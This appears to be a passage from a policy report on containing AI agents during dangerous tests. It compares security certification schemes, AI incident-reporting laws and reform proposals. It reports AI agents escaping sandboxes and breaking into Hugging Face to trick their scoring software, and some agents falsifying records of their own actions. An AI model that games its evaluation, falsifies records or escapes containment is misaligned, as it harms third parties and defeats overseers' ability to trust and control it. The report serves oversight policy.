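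The programme was meant to check compliance with existing rules, yet it took longer to set up than most standards take to write. Suppliers objected to the first version's complexity and cost, and the Pentagon simplified it in November 2021. According to GAO, the Pentagon estimates that an assessment costs $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The Pentagon published the rule establishing the revised programme in October 2024. The first phase, based on self-assessment, started on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were to become a regular requirement a year later.

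DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) found that the Pentagon also failed to effectively carry out its process for approving assessment firms. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that auditors reviewed 11 of 48 approved firms. Two had no signed agreement and code of conduct, and for four, officials hadn't verified the qualifications of the person in charge of quality.

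There were also too few assessment firms. ExecutiveGov puts the number at 92 in December 2025, and the Cyber AB counted more than 110 the following August. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who wanted thousands. About 2,000 suppliers had obtained certificates by August 2026, but the Pentagon estimated in its rule that some 76,600 would need one. Since a certificate lasts three years, assessors would have to issue around 2,100 a month indefinitely, and they had averaged a little over 100. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, which would have required a roughly twentyfold increase in that monthly rate.

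GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon hadn't documented how it would cope if private firms couldn't do all the cybersecurity assessments. On 13 July the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cites the shortage of assessors and the cost to small businesses. An accompanying memo told officials to remove the requirement for outside assessments from contracts, including the government-run assessments at the top level, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Self-assessment remained compulsory.

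Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that more than half of about 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause. Many respondents were companies that would have had to pay for assessments. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected to certification itself, because it checks a company at one moment while threats keep changing. Officials would still make selected assessments during the pause. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). There was no sign that compulsory outside assessments had resumed by early December.

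Certificates go out of date, as Davies says, but so do self-assessments, which are also less accurate to begin with. The objections about cost and capacity are stronger. Perhaps a few dozen organisations run dangerous tests on frontier models, so a containment standard would have far fewer users and could probably avoid the queue. But it would face a shortage of expertise, because few people outside the developers and testing firms know how to attack a sandbox.

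CMMC also requires suppliers to meet the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. The Pentagon's choice spares suppliers from changing everything halfway through, but it means a certificate can confirm compliance with requirements that NIST has replaced. A containment standard that named particular tools would be out of date within months.

### Encryption products wait for their certificates

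FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST issued the first edition in January 1994, and in 1995 it opened a testing programme with Canada's signals intelligence agency. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its module. The laboratory sends its results to the programme, where government reviewers decide whether to issue a certificate. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use certified modules, so manufacturers that want to sell to them need a certificate.

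The organization writing this standard has changed, while laboratories and government reviewers have continued to do the testing and certification. ISO and IEC based an international standard on NIST's second edition and later revised it. In 2019 NIST replaced most of its own text with their 2012 text. A containment standard could also begin as government guidance and later become an ISO text, though the seven years between ISO's edition and NIST's adoption of it would be far too long.

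According to early figures from the programme, published in 2002, laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules and documentation errors in 158. Manufacturers had submitted these products voluntarily and presumably believed they were ready. This is the most direct evidence in any of the cases that outside checking improves security, because the laboratories found the flaws before the products received certificates. It helps that the laboratories tested the product itself, whereas a CMMC assessor spends much of the time on documents and interviews.

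The wait for a certificate can be long. The developers of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the internet, released version 3.0 in September 2021 and had a certificate for its encryption module in under a year. The certificate for version 3.1.2, released in August 2023, took 19 months. It arrived in March 2025, in the same week that the developers ended support for the 3.1 series. NIST has been trying to automate parts of the review because people can no longer keep up with the submissions.

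Repairs are a bigger problem. A certificate covers one exact version of a module, so when the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the fixed version is uncertified until the programme approves the change. In the meantime, a federal customer may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired but uncertified one.

In December 2013 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that one random number generator in their certified module had never worked, although laboratories had tested it. The fix needed only one line of code, but they left the generator broken because changing the module would have meant going through certification again. Few people minded, because the generator was Dual EC, which many cryptographers believed the NSA had deliberately weakened. NIST had included Dual EC in a standard it developed with the NSA's help, and withdrew the generator in 2014. The episode is another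 reason for intelligence agencies to advise on a containment standard rather than lead the drafting.

Certification can even introduce a flaw. In 2019 Yubico, which makes security keys for logging in to computers, found that its FIPS-certified keys could produce partly predictable numbers just after start-up. The cause was data left over from the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires, and Yubico's ordinary keys didn't have the problem. Yubico had a certificate for the corrected version about six weeks after finding the flaw, so a small change to a single product can evidently be certified much faster than a new module.

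Even six weeks would be a long time to leave a known flaw in a sandbox. A containment standard could let testers close a route or fix a flaw immediately and tell the certifier afterwards, but require approval before they open a new route. The certificate should also lapse when a substantially stronger model arrives, and so should any clearance for internet access.

### Keeping an agent in

One of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 is close to the example rule, which bans outbound internet access unless a named person approves it. Suppliers must block network traffic in both directions by default and allow it only by exception. PCI DSS also restricts outbound traffic from card systems, because thieves have to get the card numbers out. A containment standard could reuse much of this wording.

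The assumptions behind these frameworks are less suitable for AI testing. The frameworks are mostly designed to keep attackers out, and their controls on outbound traffic are usually aimed at intruders. In a cyber test, the tester deliberately puts the agent inside, and the agent can use a route the tester has approved, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server. Frameworks do cover employees who misuse their access, but partly through training, background checks and fear of prosecution, which are not much use against an AI agent.

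The agent also changes faster than most attackers do. FIPS 140 stayed in its second edition for 18 years, and although attacks improved in that time, a module well made in 2001 could still be reasonably safe some years later. A sandbox may fail to contain the next model, so a certifier would need access to the newest models to check it properly, whereas laboratories that test encryption have never needed anything comparable from their customers.

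Self-assessments should be easier to check in containment than in the defence industry, where a supplier reduces 110 judgements to one number. If the tester sends the customer the raw log of its attempt to make the forbidden connection, the customer can read the log or repeat the attempt instead of trusting the tester's opinion of its own work. The log wouldn't show whether the monitoring was good enough or whether AISI should have approved internet access, and an organisation is likely to judge itself generously on those questions.

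Card fraud also leaves evidence, while an escaped agent may leave none. When criminals use stolen cards, banks can look for a shop where all the cards were previously used and so find a breach the shop missed. Target learned of its breach from the US Justice Department. Nobody had a comparable signal for the oldest of Anthropic's breaches, which went unnoticed for months. A certified tester with no reported incidents may therefore have good containment, or it may have had a breach it hasn't yet discovered.

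## Who can make the rules binding and check compliance?

The containment texts of 2026 lack an enforcement threat like the one that makes shops follow the card companies' rules. A testing firm that ignores the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA breaks no rule unless a legislature, customer, insurer or court gives those practices some force.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A law can refer to a standard instead of spelling out the requirements. The EU does this by presuming that a company following a recognised standard complies with the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is looser. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they use national and international standards and industry best practice, and then follow it. If a developer's framework included the example rule on outbound internet access, the state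 could seek a penalty when the developer broke it.

A developer can avoid this by leaving the rule out of the framework it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to match California's law and the EU's code of practice, and it keeps its internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. A lawyer would probably advise this separation, but it leaves the company's strictest rules among the hardest for California to enforce.

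Contracts work faster. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A partner that fails to meet them can lose the work. But if an agent breaks into another company's database, that company usually can't sue for breach of contract, because it isn't a party to the contract.

Governments can also set conditions as buyers. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on procurement and agency performance already provides the authority to require better AI evaluation. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* (2026) advises public agencies to verify an agent's boundary, assume that it can fail, and test the means of shutting the agent off before they need it. An agency could similarly ask a developer for proof of containment. But the Pentagon's suspension of outside checks on its suppliers suggests that a buyer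 may drop a condition when too few suppliers can meet it.

Insurers can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because faulty wiring was costing them money. Those insurers could learn from many fires, but escaped AI agents have produced few, if any, claims. An insurer that can't price a risk may exclude it, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct what an agent did, and to revise their insurance assumptions accordingly.

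Courts can use a voluntary standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Following common practice helps a defendant but isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A tester that gave agents open internet access because everyone else did might be held liable for the same reason.

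The October practices could therefore matter in court even though they are voluntary. If a tester's containment failed in 2027, the tester could hardly argue that nobody had recommended attacking the controls before relying on them. Legislators could also offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. Safe harbours were among the topics of CSIS's August panel, *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. A safe harbour would encourage companies to adopt the standard, but if the standard were weak, victims would lose the chance to challenge it in those lawsuits.

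### What the laws say about tests

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Test environments | Security measures mostly protect the model's weights from theft | No technical rules, but the framework must cover risks from internal use | Close to California's |
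| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Standards | Companies can rely on the code until European standards exist | The framework must explain how the developer uses them | Close to California's |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

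None of the three specifies how to isolate a model during a test. They affect containment mainly through incident reports, so their effect depends largely on what counts as an incident.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported. The laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

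Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, before anyone outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's August investigation found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. This makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, although they were trying to fool the software that scored their test, not OpenAI's staff. It would still be hard to show that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

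The other operators had even less to report under the state laws. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so the deception category wouldn't apply to them. Irregular and AISI don't develop frontier models, and the state laws impose their duties on developers. A law could therefore require excellent reports from developers and still not cover a supplier whose machines are connected to the internet by mistake.

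The EU code is somewhat better suited to these failures because it lists cyberattacks among reportable breaches. But the EU's duties apply to models on its market, and about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI could argue that most of the episode fell outside the Act. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Neither California's nor New York's AI law provides a comparable inspection power.

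The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition of a safety incident. It included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted the original definition much more easily.

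The federal government may still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December a presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can set aside a state statute. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress in late September 2026 to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies, which suggests that Congress hadn't settled the matter by then. Short of an override, California's law also lets the state accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

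### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It calls for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as continued self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering whether to give it legal force.

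*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to each have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

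These internal standards could include a containment rule, but each company would write its own, so an auditor could certify that a developer had fully complied with a weak rule. Naming one outside standard for all six companies to follow would fix this with little effort. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that breaks a public promise may face some legal risk even without a new law.

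*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning is firm, but a company deciding whether to report a minor breach would want to know what counts as an incident and what the penalty is for not reporting one.

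### Proposals made after the incidents

| Proposal | Would it cover a failed test? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aalok Mehta's paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank | Yes | A recommendation |
| Mandatory reporting and investigation, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) | Yes | A recommendation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | A House bill with no sign of passage; it lapses on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it |
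| Dario Amodei's plan | Through outside testing and evaluators inside companies | An outline for legislation |

Mehta published the paper on 24 August. According to the summary in UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Out of Bounds*, it calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger requirements to evaluate models. Of the four proposals, this one responds most directly to the summer's failures.

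On the same day, LawAI, a legal research institute, co-hosted an event with CSIS. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs LawAI's US policy work, said there that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, with the power to investigate serious cases (LawAI, 2026). Under the system Arnold and Llerena had described in their July article, a report would be due when an event revealed something unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security, even if nobody was hurt. An agency would adjust the definition of a reportable event over time.

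That test would have covered the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases, including Google's, where the model stopped on its own. It is also vague, so companies might report everything or very little until the agency explained it. Current state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, but investigators would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

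Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut a system down. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response.

But the bill defines an incident as something that happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic as warning shots, and both began inside structured tests. A court might decide that a test ends once the agent reaches someone else's servers, but Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that makes an exception for agents that escape the test environment. The rest of the exclusion should stay, because developers would run fewer dangerous tests if every alarming result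 became a federal incident.

A shutdown power would also have done little for Anthropic or Irregular, because neither knew that anything needed shutting down.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the broadest plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators could matter most for containment, since they might notice the kind of unintended internet access that an OpenAI team saw in May. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo does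 this kind of work and would benefit from such a rule, but it is right that the incident arose much earlier than such testing.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. Chen makes the economic argument that the largest developers are presenting themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules and can absorb compliance costs that smaller rivals can't.

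The terms of California's law and Amodei's plan partly address the concern that such rules protect leading developers. In California, the duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. A start-up below that revenue line still has to report critical incidents once it trains such a model, but the report is short. Amodei's plan also applies to frontier developers. Its waiting period would burden the leaders most, since they would have much stronger models to hold back, so the plan seems poorly suited to protecting Anthropic's position.

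The objection is stronger when it comes to the details. California's law refers to "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest developers will have a large say in any consensus. If they wrote a containment standard around equipment that only they can afford, a law that looked neutral would enforce it. A revenue threshold doesn't solve this, because a rival would have to meet the same standard once its revenue passed the threshold. The better protection is to keep any single industry from controlling the text the law refers to.

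None of the state laws puts duties on evaluators, and LawAI's reporting scheme is aimed at developers, which should ease worries about the burden on small evaluators. The scheme would also limit the work of reporting, for instance by accepting a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report later, or by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Mandatory outside testing could bring evaluators more business.

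Small testing firms would bear the cost through their contracts. A developer that is liable for a breach will pass strict requirements on to its testers, as Anthropic has begun to do, and a firm with a few dozen staff can't easily refuse. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring evidence that is cheap to produce, such as a log of a failed connection, which costs far less than a live monitoring system like AISI's. A small firm that can't afford live monitoring could still run tests in an environment that a developer or government institute provides, though it would then depend on that host.

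### METR's investigations

Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR to look into the Hugging Face breach. METR worked with Redwood Research, another non-profit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, rather than the two initially planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and nine of its researchers answered questions. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

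OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms and state whether the removals mattered. It noted one removal, about how the research model was trained. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, which left out the first unintended internet access in May. The agreed questions were about what the agents did and why, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the planned repairs.

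An inspector checking a containment standard would start with those subjects. The report is good evidence about the agents. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it, which corrected the early view that they mainly wanted to steal answers. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. But the report can't establish whether OpenAI's environment met any particular rule, or whether the new one does.

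The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, because there was far too much for three people. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators acknowledge that it made errors they were slow to catch, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. An inspector with more time could have used several companies' models and compared the answers.

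In September, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December, METR did not appear to have published its findings. METR says its standard policy is not to take payment for independent assessments.

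Publication terms have varied even between METR's other projects at Anthropic. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the review of its August risk report outright, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic could also redact material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion.

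The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. For the worst cases, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with permission to run the models and study the training data. That is more than it got at OpenAI, where it had to negotiate for everything. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, already has the kind of authority METR wants. It can subpoena records and publish without an airline's permission.

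### Do outside evaluations change what companies do?

More outside assessors are gaining access to AI companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the further question of how to make sure such access produces useful results.

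The best available figures show few documented responses to evaluation findings from either companies or governments. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

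The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a developer that fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator, or without announcing the fix, would count as having made no documented response. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security fixes quiet. But Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee any action.

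Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the Forum's more detailed conditions and found that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The conditions also can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access next time if its report is harsh. Legislators could close the gaps in the employment check by requiring a waiting period between jobs. Evaluators would still fear losing access as long as developers choose them, which is a good argument for having a public body assign evaluators instead.

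A public body isn't automatically independent either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An evaluator that depends on developers for access and an agency that reports to politicians could both have reasons to soften findings, though probably different ones.

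The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up, like those regulators have in other industries. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty would have applied awkwardly to Irregular in August, when it was waiting for its customers to comment, but it would at least have given the customers a deadline.
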